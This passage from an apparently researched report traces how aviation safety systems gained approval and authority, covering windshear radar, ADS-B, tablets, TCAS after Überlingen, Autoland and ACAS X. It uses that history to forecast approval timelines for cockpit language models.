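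On August 2, 1985, a Delta L-1011 flew into a microburst while approaching Dallas–Fort Worth. More than 130 people died, and again the gauges detected the windshear too late. Pilot training was the quickest improvement to organize, and the FAA announced a contract for it that November. In April 1986 it combined its work on training, ground sensors, airborne sensors and weather research into one national program.

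NASA researchers in that program expressed the danger as a single number, the F-factor. It is the rate at which the tailwind increases, divided by the acceleration due to gravity, plus the speed of the downdraft divided by the aircraft's airspeed. If an aircraft flying at 150 knots meets a 10-knot downdraft and a tailwind that grows by 2 knots every second, the F-factor is about 0.17. The aircraft then needs extra thrust equal to about 17% of its weight to hold its speed and flight path. The research indicated that crews could avoid or survive a microburst with 15 to 20 seconds of warning.

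The FAA proposed requiring airborne windshear detection in 1979 but dropped the proposal because no adequate equipment existed. It imposed the requirement in 1988, over the objections of some airlines that did not want to pay for equipment of doubtful value. The first units could warn a crew only after the aircraft had entered the windshear.

### The radar that was late for Charlotte

Doppler radar measures how fast raindrops and other particles are moving toward or away from it, so it can detect microbursts before aircraft fly into them. The airport version is called Terminal Doppler Weather Radar. Mozdzanowska and Hansman's *Crisis Events as a Catalyst for Change*, a shorter paper on the same research, attributes its installation to the crash of a USAir DC-9 at Charlotte, North Carolina, on July 2, 1994, which killed 37 people.

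The FAA had ordered the radars about six years earlier. In the summer of 1984, researchers had used Doppler radar to give pilots live microburst advisories at Denver. The FAA then started a dedicated program at Lincoln Laboratory and issued its *System Requirements Statement for the Terminal Doppler Weather Radar System* (1987). *Supporting the Deployment of the Terminal Doppler Weather Radar (TDWR)* (Evans and Bernella, 1994) describes a successful operational demonstration at Denver in 1988. Raytheon won the production contract the same year, and its radar was in operational testing by May 1993, according to *Preliminary results of the weather testing component* (1993).

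Charlotte was fifth on the original delivery list, with delivery due in October 1993. But the FAA could not agree on a price with the owner of the site, and by the time of the crash Charlotte had dropped to 38th of 47, with delivery due in December 1995. *New Storm Detectors Delayed* (1994), a Washington Post report carried by the Roanoke Times, calculated that on the original schedule the radar would have been working by July 1994, barring other delays. Neighbors were also blocking radars planned for Kennedy and LaGuardia.

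The FAA commissioned its first radar on July 10, eight days after the crash. A radar normally took three to six months to get running after delivery, so the crash cannot have prompted that installation. It did create some urgency, and Aviation Week's *FAA Speeds Installation* reports that the agency tried to speed up the remaining work.

The Charlotte crew also got no useful warning from their cockpit equipment. Their DC-9 had a windshear system, but its software delayed alerts while the wing flaps were moving, to prevent nuisance warnings. The NTSB found that this delay shortened the possible warning by about seven seconds, leaving only 3 to 4 seconds before impact, too little for an escape. It also listed crew errors and the lack of up-to-date windshear information from controllers among the probable causes.

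The FAA's *Terminal Doppler Weather Radar (TDWR)* describes Charlotte as the last windshear-related accident. The radar probably helped prevent later ones, along with pilot training and airborne warnings. Yet the FAA had struggled to justify buying it, because its analysis found that windshear accidents were too rare for the safety benefit alone to cover the cost. Supporters won approval by adding the value of keeping airports open longer in bad weather.

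### The MIT study of 27 changes

Mozdzanowska and Hansman selected their cases from American commercial aviation since the 1950s. Each was a planned or completed change that responded to an identified problem and had a lasting or potentially lasting effect. Four cases concerned safety, two security, 18 capacity and three the environment. They deliberately included successful, failed and unfinished changes, and a mix of technology, construction and new procedures. They examined seven cases in depth, including terrain and windshear warnings, and interviewed 17 people, among them Bateman.

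From these cases they built a model of change as a feedback loop:

1. People in aviation notice that something is going wrong and define the problem. An accident can spread this awareness to the public.
2. Regulators, airlines, unions and others work out what they stand to gain or lose, and then bargain over what to do.
3. Whoever is responsible for the chosen change works out the details, gets the necessary approvals and puts it into service. Objections can send the matter back to step 2.
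4. The change affects how the system performs, and people notice any problems that remain.

Research supplies the options for step 2. It can finish long before an accident, as with GPWS, or start because of one.

Accidents act as catalysts in this model by attracting public attention, which presses officials to overcome opposition that might otherwise last for years. To see which accidents attract attention, the researchers searched the front pages of the *New York Times* from 1940 to 2003. Crashes of American airliners in the United States received the most coverage, and crashes with well-known people aboard were more likely to make the front page. Attention fades quickly. Five of the nine *Times* articles they list on the Dulles crash appeared in the first two days.

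Officials under pressure adopt whatever solution is available, regardless of quality, and it may then stay in place for a long time. The researchers therefore recommend developing solutions before an accident creates demand for them.

The study gives examples of opponents using approval processes to block change. Lawsuits over environmental reviews and permits helped delay a runway at Boston for more than 30 years. A union of FAA technical staff questioned the safety of new workstations for controllers while negotiating a labor contract, and the dispute added $460 million to the cost and delayed the start by four years. The researchers call this tactic the "safety veto", though they accept that the same process lets people raise genuine concerns. The timing of the union's objection is suspicious but does not prove the objection wrong.

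### Does a waiting solution bring a quick mandate?

The exploratory study derived its theory from these cases, so they cannot fully test it. Only four of them concern safety, which is too few to show how often an accident leads to a rule. The dates can still show whether the claim fits the history it came from. The intervals below run from the date of each accident.

| Accident | What was available | What followed |
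|---|---|---|
| Dulles, December 1974 | GPWS, already in airline service | Mandate after 23 days |
| New York, June 1975 | No working detector | Research, then ground sensors after 3 years |
| Dallas, August 1985 | Weak ground sensors and a tested radar concept | Airborne mandate after about 3 years, first radar after 9 |
| Charlotte, July 1994 | Radars on order since 1988 | Attempt to speed up installation |
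| Cali, December 1995 | EGPWS, not yet certified | Approval after 11 months, mandate after 4 years |

The Dulles accident is the most convincing case. Between November 30 and December 24, the FAA reversed its position on GPWS, although neither the system nor the arguments for it had improved. The accident seems to be the only plausible explanation. The New York accident also fits the claim, since public pressure could not produce a windshear detector when nobody knew how to build one.

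The Cali accident fits this pattern less well. The FAA had an approved system within a year and a recommendation from the vice president's commission three months later, but took another three years to require the system. Mozdzanowska and Hansman suggest that the pressure to act eased while the agency worked on certification and the public forgot the accident. Airlines' voluntary purchases may also have made a rule seem less urgent. A ready solution therefore makes a quick mandate possible but does not guarantee one, and even a year's delay may be enough to lose the opportunity.

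Most of these accidents did little to bring about a first approval, which matters more for forecasting. Airlines were using GPWS three years before Dulles, and the radar was in testing a year before Charlotte. EGPWS is the main exception. It was already well advanced before Cali, but the FAA sped up its certification after the accident, partly by basing the requirements on Honeywell's design.

### The five dates for each system

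| System | First proposal | Working prototype | First approval | Mandate | First binding or automatic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPWS | Late 1960s | About 1970 | 1971 | December 1974 | No single date |
| EGPWS | Early 1990s | By 1995 | November 1996 | March 2000 | No single date |
| Ground windshear sensors | 1976 | 1977 | September 1978 | None | None |
| Airborne windshear warning | By 1979 | By 1988 | By 1988 | 1988 | No single date |
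| Terminal Doppler radar | Late 1977 | Summer 1984 | July 1994 | None | None |

The approval date for GPWS is the year airlines began installing it. The dates for airborne windshear warnings are the least precise. The radar's start date is when the FAA joined a military and civilian weather radar project, hoping it would also protect airports. Pilots received live radar advisories in 1984, but only in a trial, so 1994 counts as the approval date. The government installed the radar and the ground sensors itself, so neither had a mandate. Both only inform people, whereas each airline's procedures determined how far a crew had to obey a cockpit warning.

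Based on these dates, the wait from first proposal to first approval was about two years for the ground sensors, two to four for GPWS, around five for EGPWS, up to nine for airborne windshear warnings and nearly 17 for the radar. The contrast with TCAS arises partly because its wait is counted from decades before anyone could build the device, while the GPWS and EGPWS waits are counted from when the eventual manufacturer took up the idea. If a 1950s article proposing an automatic terrain alarm were found, the GPWS wait would be much closer to the others.

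## Cancelled and slow programmes, and the quick approval of cockpit tablets, 1978–2026

Collision, terrain and windshear warnings all eventually reached service, but two of the FAA's most ambitious programs from the same decades did not. In 1994 the agency cancelled the Microwave Landing System, after more than 20 years of work, and abandoned the Advanced Automation System, the centerpiece of its plan to modernize air traffic control. A forecast based only on systems that reached service would overestimate the chance of approval.

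Two other changes succeeded but took a long time, partly because they work well only when most aircraft have the equipment. Tablets did not have this problem, and airline crews were using iPads in all phases of flight within two years of the iPad's release.

### A landing system overtaken by satellites

Since 1938, pilots have landed in poor visibility with the Instrument Landing System (ILS), which guides them to the runway along fixed radio beams. Nearby buildings and terrain can distort the beams, so some sites cannot have an ILS. The Microwave Landing System (MLS) was meant to sweep its beams across a much wider area, so aircraft could also approach along curved or steeper paths. The FAA began developing it in the 1970s as part of an international initiative, according to GAO's *Airspace System* (1992). The International Civil Aviation Organization chose a standard design in 1978.

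The economic case for MLS was already in doubt. GAO reported the same year that the FAA had no transition plan and no cost-benefit analysis that the Department of Transportation would accept. Civil and military users thought existing equipment would meet all but the most demanding needs through the 1990s. Ten years later the FAA still planned to replace ILS with MLS. In 1992 GAO found that MLS met all the requirements for precision landings, but warned that the industry might not use it fully because other systems were available and the cockpit equipment was expensive.

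By then the FAA was also developing landing guidance based on satellite navigation. GAO recommended funding all the alternatives until officials could compare them properly. In June 1994 the FAA decided that satellites and ILS together would serve users best and, according to GAO, cancelled MLS as a result. Some European airports went ahead with MLS, and AIN's *FAA cuts LAAS funding, leaving program in limbo* (2007) mentions installations at London Heathrow and elsewhere.

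MLS therefore failed in the United States even though it worked. The existing system was good enough for most airlines, and a more promising one appeared before they had to switch. Developers of cockpit language models face the same two risks. Crews already have checklists and manuals that work, and a newer kind of AI could make a language model obsolete while its developer is still collecting evidence for approval.

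### The Advanced Automation System

The FAA announced the Advanced Automation System (AAS) in 1983 and expected to finish it in 1996. It was supposed to replace the computers, software and displays that controllers used in airport towers, approach facilities and en-route centers, and to give controllers more automated help as traffic grew. IBM won the contract.

GAO (1995) found that the estimated total cost had grown from $2.5 billion in 1983 to $7.6 billion in 1994 and the schedule had slipped by eight years. The FAA then split the work into three smaller projects, which it expected to cost $6 billion and deliver less. These figures are estimates of total cost and do not show how much the FAA had spent. *System Transition*, Mozdzanowska's MIT thesis, gives nearly $6 billion as the cost by the time of cancellation, but that figure looks like the estimate for the three replacements.

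Mozdzanowska also reports that GAO attributed the failure to an overambitious original plan, poorly specified requirements and poor supervision by the FAA. Even after the program was split up, the new en-route software was still unstable in March 1995. Another successor was the set of controller workstations that the technicians' union later challenged during its contract dispute.

AAS was an extreme case, but delays were common. GAO examined 15 major modernization projects in 1995 and found that nine were an average of five years behind their original dates for the first working site. It had no comparable dates for the other six. The FAA can therefore be slow to introduce equipment even when it is the buyer. SMART, the AI-supported planning system that the FAA introduced in 2026, had an easier start because it works alongside the air traffic control system rather than replacing it.

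### When everyone has to equip

Aircraft cruising above 29,000 feet used to stay at least 2,000 feet apart vertically, twice the gap at lower altitudes, because pressure altimeters are less accurate in thin air. At 35,000 feet, a given error in measuring pressure causes about three times the altitude error it would at sea level. Reduced vertical separation cut the gap to 1,000 feet, which added six cruising levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet.

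According to Mozdzanowska's thesis, planners considered the smaller gap when they first agreed on 2,000 feet, but they couldn't adopt it until altimeters improved. In a shorter paper, Mozdzanowska and Hansman count 23 years of delay before the FAA introduced it in domestic airspace in 2005, which puts the start in 1982, when international studies of the change began. The first approval came sooner, and airlines started using the smaller gap over the North Atlantic in March 1997, about 15 years after those studies began.

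Controllers must keep the old distance around any aircraft without accurate altimeters, so an airline that upgraded early would gain little while many others had not. The FAA dealt with this in January 2005 by closing the affected altitudes to most unapproved aircraft on the day it introduced the new spacing.

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) had a similar problem. An aircraft with ADS-B Out works out its position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it about once a second. Controllers can use the broadcasts to supplement or replace radar. ADS-B In receives broadcasts, which lets a pilot see nearby traffic on a display and hear alerts about it.

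If a third of aircraft have both halves and encounters are random, an owner who buys the equipment can exchange positions with the other aircraft in only one encounter in three. Across the whole fleet, both aircraft have it in only one encounter in nine. The first owners pay the full price for a small benefit, so each owner has a reason to let others buy first. Having to wait for the rest of the fleet also makes the investment less attractive, because at the 7% annual discount rate that Mozdzanowska assumes in the thesis, a benefit ten years away is worth about half as much as one today.

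In *The Dynamics of Air Transportation System Transition*, Mozdzanowska, Weibel and colleagues compared who would benefit from ADS-B over the Gulf of Mexico if a third of flights used it and if all of them did. If a third did, helicopter operators could track their own fleets, and airlines with a hub in the region would see some benefit. Most other benefits, including closer spacing between aircraft, would come only once nearly all aircraft were equipped, and the FAA would gain little before then.

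A regulator can break this deadlock by paying for the equipment or by requiring it. In Alaska, the FAA's Capstone project reimbursed owners for satellite receivers, displays and ADS-B equipment. The project went from initial funding in 1999 to operational use in 2001. Alaska also had patchy radar coverage, harsh weather and strong political support, so the payments do not fully explain the speed.

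For the rest of the country, the FAA issued a rule in May 2010 requiring owners to install ADS-B Out by January 1, 2020 if they wanted to fly in the busiest airspace or above 10,000 feet. The rule did not cover ADS-B In, because the FAA considered its uses too immature to justify a requirement.

A language model that helps one crew with its own aircraft would largely avoid this problem because, like a terrain warning, it could be useful on the first aircraft to carry it. The long waits for reduced separation and nationwide ADS-B are therefore poor guides to this use, and are more relevant to a model that negotiates routes with other aircraft or with controllers' computers.

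### ADS-B In before and after the Washington collision

The National Transportation Safety Board has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). After two sightseeing planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, the board asked the FAA to require both ADS-B In and ADS-B Out for air tours in busy areas. It repeated the request in October 2023. The FAA replied in November 2024 that current requirements were adequate and that it would "not pursue additional ADS-B operator requirements at this time".

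Less than three months later, on January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was circling to land in the dark. The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear.

The jet had TCAS, but not ADS-B In. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the investigators' analysis of what each system could have done. About 20 seconds before impact, TCAS announced "traffic, traffic". It gave no instruction to climb or descend because the designers had suppressed such instructions below 900 feet during descent, to avoid needless maneuvers near airports. Both pilots were busy with the landing, and the helicopter's lights were hard to pick out against the city.

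The investigators simulated an ADS-B system with spoken alerts. It would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision that traffic was straight ahead, below them and three miles away. A second warning would have followed 35 seconds before the collision. The crew would have known where to look without first checking a display, but the simulation cannot establish that two busy pilots would have acted in time.

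The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out either, because its transponder settings were incorrect. The board concluded that this did not contribute to the accident, since radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet could not have received the broadcast. But FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* says the extra time to react depends on working equipment in both aircraft.

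The NTSB blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach and for failing to review the route or act on warnings. It also faulted the air traffic system for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. The board did not consider missing equipment the main cause, but *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including one to require ADS-B In wherever the FAA already requires ADS-B Out.

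The FAA changed the airspace much faster than the equipment rules. It restricted flights around the airport immediately, and on March 14, 2025, about six weeks after the collision, it removed the dangerous section of the helicopter route. An FAA official told the board's investigative hearing that the agency now supported requiring ADS-B In. As with TCAS after Cerritos, the agency had reversed its position although the technology had changed little.

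Congress took longer to agree. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. The House voted 264–133 in favor in February 2026, according to The Lobby News' *ROTOR Act*, but its procedure required a two-thirds majority, which the bill would have reached if one opponent had switched sides. In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396–10. DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026) notes that early drafts left the equipment specifications to the FAA, but the final House version set a deadline of December 31, 2031.

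The two chambers then negotiated for months, mainly over military aircraft. On December 7, 2026, their leaders announced a combined bill with the same deadline. The bill would also stop the military from using an exemption for sensitive missions to avoid broadcasting positions on routine flights (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it, so ADS-B In was not yet mandatory. The safety board still listed 47 of its 50 recommendations as open (Daleo, 2026, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*).

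If the bill becomes law and Congress does not move the deadline, every covered aircraft will have ADS-B In about 23 years after the board first recommended it, and 30 years after pilots began using it in Alaska. The collision clearly revived the proposal, but the deal still took more than 22 months. By comparison, Congress ordered TCAS 16 months after Cerritos, and the FAA required ground proximity warnings 23 days after the Dulles crash. The military's objections and the number of owners affected seem more likely reasons for the difference than the technology, which had been ready for years.

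### Why tablets were quick

Pilots used to carry heavy bags of charts and manuals. Electronic flight bags, such as tablets, replace some or all of that paper. Some pilots used laptops to calculate takeoff speeds in the early 1990s, and by the end of the decade people were proposing to replace the whole bag. The FAA's first guidance on these devices, published in 2002, allowed portable computers to display documents and charts and perform routine calculations without being certified as part of the aircraft.

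Apple began selling the iPad in April 2010. In February 2011, after a three-month trial, the FAA let the charter company Executive Jet Management use it in place of paper charts. During the trial, 55 pilots used the tablet on 250 flights in ten types of aircraft. The company also had to show that the tablet would not interfere with aircraft equipment and would keep working if the cabin suddenly lost pressure. In December 2011, American Airlines received permission to use iPads in all phases of flight, starting with its Boeing 777s.

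These approvals were quick for several reasons. The charts had the same content as the paper ones they replaced, and crews could keep the paper on board during a trial. An operator could apply for its own fleet without waiting for other airlines or for a new rule. Apple had already developed and sold the hardware for other purposes. The iPad was first approved ten months after its release, but more than ten years after the proposals of the late 1990s.

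The FAA limited tablets to applications whose failure would have only a minor effect. For years it also barred airlines from showing the aircraft's own position on a tablet's charts in flight, in case pilots used it to navigate. The FAA allowed this in a 2017 revision, about 15 years after the first guidance, but only as an aid. Private pilots had been using similar moving maps for much of that time.

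Permitted functions can still contribute to serious errors. In March 2009 an Emirates crew in Melbourne entered a takeoff weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 into their electronic flight bag. The computer worked correctly but used the weight it was given, and the Airbus A340 struck its tail and barely got off the ground with 275 people aboard. The safety of this kind of application depends on a second pilot or another source catching such mistakes.

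The Washington helicopter crew also had tablets, with an application that could display nearby traffic. In a simulation, the application produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But the pilots were flying low at night with night-vision goggles, and the tablets were probably strapped to their thighs. The tablets' audio was not connected to their helmets, so they could not have heard an alert over the noise. The board thought they were probably not using the tablets to look for traffic.

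Congress's proposed rules reflect this weakness. The December 2026 bill would require larger aircraft to have integrated ADS-B In systems with visible and audible alerts, but would let some other aircraft use portable devices. AOPA's *Bill introduced to address DC accident* reports that tens of thousands of private pilots already use portable receivers.

An airline could use the tablet route to introduce a language model that searches its manuals. The model could show the original page with each answer so the crew could check the answer against it, and the airline could keep its existing search tool during a trial. Getting approval for emergency procedures written by the model would be much harder, because a wrong step might look as convincing as a correct one.

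Regulators might quickly permit software that searches manuals, but an airline that later wanted it to recommend actions would have to justify that function separately. The moving-map case suggests that the second approval could take much longer, even if the software was already on every pilot's tablet.

### The five dates for each case

| System | First proposal | Working prototype | First approval | Mandate | First binding or automatic use |
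|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave Landing System | Early 1970s | By 1978 | **Cancelled June 1994** before national use | None | None |
| Advanced Automation System | 1983 | Incomplete | **Cancelled 1994** | None | None |
| Reduced vertical separation | 1982 | No single date | March 1997 | January 2005, for most domestic flights at the affected altitudes | Not applicable |
| ADS-B Out | Early 1990s | Mid-1990s | 2001, in Alaska | May 2010, effective January 2020 | Not applicable |
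| ADS-B In | Early 1990s | Mid-1990s | 2001, in Alaska | None by December 7, 2026 | None |
| iPad as flight bag | 2010 | 2010 | February 2011 | None | None |

The cancellations refer to the American programs. MLS was installed in Europe, which is a reason to treat it as a failed national program rather than a technology that no regulator would accept. The start date for reduced vertical separation is uncertain because planners had the idea before the 1982 studies, and the early dates for ADS-B are approximate.

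Based on these dates, first approval took about 15 years for reduced separation, roughly ten for ADS-B and less than one for the iPad. The FAA cancelled MLS after more than 20 years and AAS after about 11. A forecast has to count these cancellations as a different outcome, not as waiting times for approval.

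## How warnings gained authority over pilots and controls, 2002–2025

United Airlines began flying with a certified version of the collision-avoidance system TCAS in January 1988, but almost 16 years passed before a clear worldwide rule required pilots to follow TCAS when a controller's instructions conflicted with it. The rule followed a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. In 2009 a regulator first allowed an airliner's autopilot to fly the avoidance maneuver.

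Automation can also lose authority. After an automated system helped cause the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing had to weaken the system before the aircraft could fly again, and Congress tightened the approval process for new designs.

### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tu-154 airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels were crossing southern Germany at 36,000 feet. Both had TCAS. One controller in Zurich was handling both planes while guiding a third aircraft toward a nearby airport from a second screen. The other controller on duty had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not get through.

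Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute. The times below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts the 757's crew to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tu-154 to descend |
| 35 | TCAS tells the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the 757 to descend faster |
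| 13 | The 757's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not notice |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people aboard |

The Tu-154's crew had already started descending when TCAS issued a climb advisory, and they kept descending. The copilot questioned this twice, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned that TCAS might have priority. The two TCAS units had coordinated opposite maneuvers, so both aircraft descended when the Tu-154's crew did not climb.

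The rules gave the crews poor guidance. In 1997 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had issued training guidance that a pilot with conflicting instructions should follow TCAS, and ICAO (2002) reminded its members of this after the accident. But the Tu-154's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. According to FlightGlobal, each crew was following its own country's procedures. ICAO's rules also let captains use their "best judgement", so neither pilot had broken them.

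TCAS might still have prevented the collision by reversing its advice, so that the Tu-154 descended and the 757 climbed. Kuchar and Drumm explain why it did not. Only the Tu-154 could start a reversal, because it had the lower transponder address. Its software assumed the crew was following the advice to climb, so until the last few seconds it predicted a safe gap. Giving the 757 priority would probably not have helped, because the software also blocked reversals when aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, as these two were throughout.

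Researchers found this weakness in ten European events, including Überlingen. In each, one aircraft flew against its advice, no reversal followed, and the two aircraft collided or nearly did. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, estimated that such events happened more than 50 times a year and might cause a collision every four years.

### From advice to obligation

A similar conflict had nearly caused two wide-body airliners to collide over Japan in January 2001. A controller's instruction contradicted TCAS, one crew flew against the TCAS advisory, and people aboard were injured. Investigators published their report on July 12, 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

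ICAO acted quickly, according to its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), asking governments on August 30, 2002, to make sure pilots knew to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller. In October the BFU recommended making this compulsory. ICAO's new provisions took effect in November 2003, about 17 months after the collision.

Under the amended procedures (ICAO, 2003), pilots must follow a resolution advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and must never maneuver in the direction opposite to the advisory. They may disregard the advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, windshear or terrain take precedence over it. Controllers already had to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported an advisory.

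The Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004) reports that TCAS advice became binding worldwide in November 2003. It presents this change as a clarification, which is fair given the 1997 guidance. The change required no new equipment or flight trials. ICAO had evidence from two accidents with the same cause and from monitoring programs that credited TCAS with improving safety in many real encounters.

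Correcting the software took much longer. Eurocontrol researchers proposed that TCAS check whether an aircraft was following its advice, and that it drop the 100-foot restriction. Engineers included these changes in TCAS version 7.1, which a European Union regulation of December 2011 made compulsory, more than nine years after the accident.

Many pilots still do not follow advisories, even though they are now binding. Lincoln Laboratory recorded the poor responses around Boston after the rule had changed. More recently, according to The Air Current, the FAA reported that 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend, with much lower rates near the ground.

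### What the FAA asks of binding advice

The FAA also demands more evidence for advice that pilots must follow than for a display of traffic. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a set of FAA slides (Maggard, 2023), classifies a missing or incorrect advisory as a "hazardous" failure and a false one as "major". If a software fault could cause a missing or incorrect advisory without alerting the crew, developers must write that software to the second strictest of five assurance levels.

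Because pilots can look outside and controllers watch the traffic, the FAA accepts a higher probability of failure than it normally would for such serious consequences. Some applicants have tried to reclassify the failure as minor, but the FAA does not allow it. This restricts emergency advice offered in the cockpit as a tablet application, because failures of such applications must be classified as no worse than minor.

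The Air Current reports that collision avoidance systems cost at least ten times as much as systems that only show traffic or give traffic alerts, because pilots have to respond to their advice and developers must meet a stricter standard.

### From advice to automatic control

TCAS cannot detect bad weather, terrain or controllers' instructions. Kuchar and Drumm call this a major reason regulators certified it only to advise. In August 2009, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certified an autopilot mode that flies TCAS advisories on the Airbus A380, although TCAS still could not detect any of these. If the autopilot is off, the mode shows the pilot how to fly the maneuver by hand.

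Airbus was linking two systems that regulators had already accepted, so it mainly needed new evidence about the link. That evidence had to show that the autopilot would fly the right maneuver and that the pilots could understand it and take over at any moment. The case for automation was that pilots often responded late, too strongly or in the wrong direction. Automatic action came about 22 years after the advice was certified and about six years after it became binding.

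**Ground collision in fighters.** The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16s in 2014. Like EGPWS, it compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, but if a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. This helps when a pilot has passed out and a spoken warning would be little use. In 2016, Auto GCAS pulled up a diving aircraft over Arizona after its student pilot passed out under high acceleration.

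Engineers first tested automatic recovery on a research F-16 in the mid-1980s, nearly 30 years before it entered service. They designed it to three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and avoid the ground. Test pilots flew at terrain to show that it acted in time, and flew low-level combat maneuvers to show that it did not act too early. A system that often took control during normal flying would have been dangerous, and pilots would have switched it off. The Air Force approves its own aircraft, so the nearly 30-year wait is weak evidence of how long the FAA would take.

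**Emergency landing.** Garmin's Autoland lands a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can activate it with a button, or it can activate itself. It selects an airport based on fuel, weather and runway length, broadcasts its actions to controllers in a synthetic voice, lands the aircraft and stops the engine. The FAA first approved it in May 2020, on the Piper M600, less than seven months after Garmin announced it. Garmin had already been developing it privately for years, so the full process leading to approval took longer.

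Autoland had no earlier version that recommended an airport and waited for the pilot to agree. Its developers had to show that it could fly and land each type of aircraft safely and that a healthy pilot could cancel it. Automatic action was probably easier to accept because the alternative in an emergency is an aircraft that nobody aboard can land. In December 2025, Autoland made its first landing in a real emergency, near Denver, after a King Air lost cabin pressure. The two pilots were conscious and chose to leave Autoland on.

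The FAA still approves Autoland one aircraft model at a time. It approved the system for the Epic E1000 AX on September 30, 2026, which let owners of aircraft already delivered start using it, according to *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop* (Comoglio, 2026).

The table gives the calculated time between advisory use and greater authority, rounded to whole years.

| System | Advisory use | Greater authority | Years between |
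|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | January 1988 | Binding worldwide, November 2003 | 16 |
| TCAS linked to autopilot | January 1988 | Automatic, August 2009 | 22 |
| Automatic ground avoidance | 1971, as GPWS in airliners | Automatic in F-16s, 2014 | 43 |
| Emergency Autoland | None | Automatic, May 2020 | No earlier stage |

The 43-year interval covers both airline and military equipment, and no airliner has made the same change. These few cases suggest that it can take decades before a system is given control over a capable crew, but that a system may have full control from the start when no capable pilot is left.

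### How ACAS X decides

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS as a long list of if-then rules. As traffic grew, those rules produced more needless alerts, and even a small change to them could have effects that were hard to predict. In the 2000s researchers proposed having a computer work out the best advice from a statistical model of how aircraft behave. The result is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives the same kinds of climb and descend advice as TCAS.

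Katz and colleagues describe the decision problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made one after another under uncertainty. It has four parts:

- **State:** the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.
- **Actions:** the available advisories, including none.
- **Transitions:** the probability of each possible next state. The other aircraft may accelerate up or down at random, and the pilot may take a variable time to respond.
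- **Costs:** a very large cost for a collision, and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The computer fills a table with the expected total cost of every action in every state. Writing *s* for the present state, *a* for an action, and *s′* and *a′* for the next state and action, the calculation is:

C(s, a) = immediate cost of a in s + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′)

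The sum covers all possible next states, weighted by their probability *P*, and assumes the lowest-cost action in each. Because each cost depends on future costs, the computer starts at the moment of possible collision and works backward in time, a method called dynamic programming.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 100. If issuing no advisory leaves a 3% chance of collision, the expected penalty is 300. If advising a climb cuts that chance to 0.5%, the expected penalty is 100 plus 50, or 150, so the system advises a climb. If the chance of collision without an advisory were only 0.5%, the expected penalty would be 50, less than that of any advisory, and the system would wait.

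Waiting is sometimes the best choice even when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. If there is still time, the other aircraft may drift up or down, and an early advisory could send the pilot the wrong way. The table also gives no advisory in the last moments if no maneuver could prevent the collision.

In flight, the sensors do not give the exact state. TCAS uses a single best estimate, whereas ACAS X considers several possible states and weights the penalties for each by its probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft is slightly above and a 30% chance that it is slightly below. Climbing carries a penalty of 900 if the other aircraft is above and 100 if it is below, and these penalties are reversed for descending. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 900 + 0.3 × 100 = 660 for climbing and 340 for descending, so ACAS X advises a descent.

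ACAS X then adds penalties for factors the table leaves out. Descending near the ground gets a higher penalty, for example, and climbing gets an extremely high one if the other aircraft has sent a "do not climb" message. When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS X finds the worst outcome of each action across all of them and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

### Why a table is easier to check

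Engineers can inspect the individual decisions in the table, even though nobody wrote them. They can look up the advice for any listed state, compare it with the advice for neighboring states and test whether the manufacturer's equipment produces the same result. Between listed states, ACAS X blends the nearest values, so the result stays within their range. A neural network learns its behavior from examples, and its output has no such guaranteed limits between the cases that engineers have tested.

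The table can still be wrong if the model behind it is wrong, for instance if pilots respond more slowly than the model assumes. Checking the entries shows that the equipment follows the design, but simulations and flights have to show that the design is safe.

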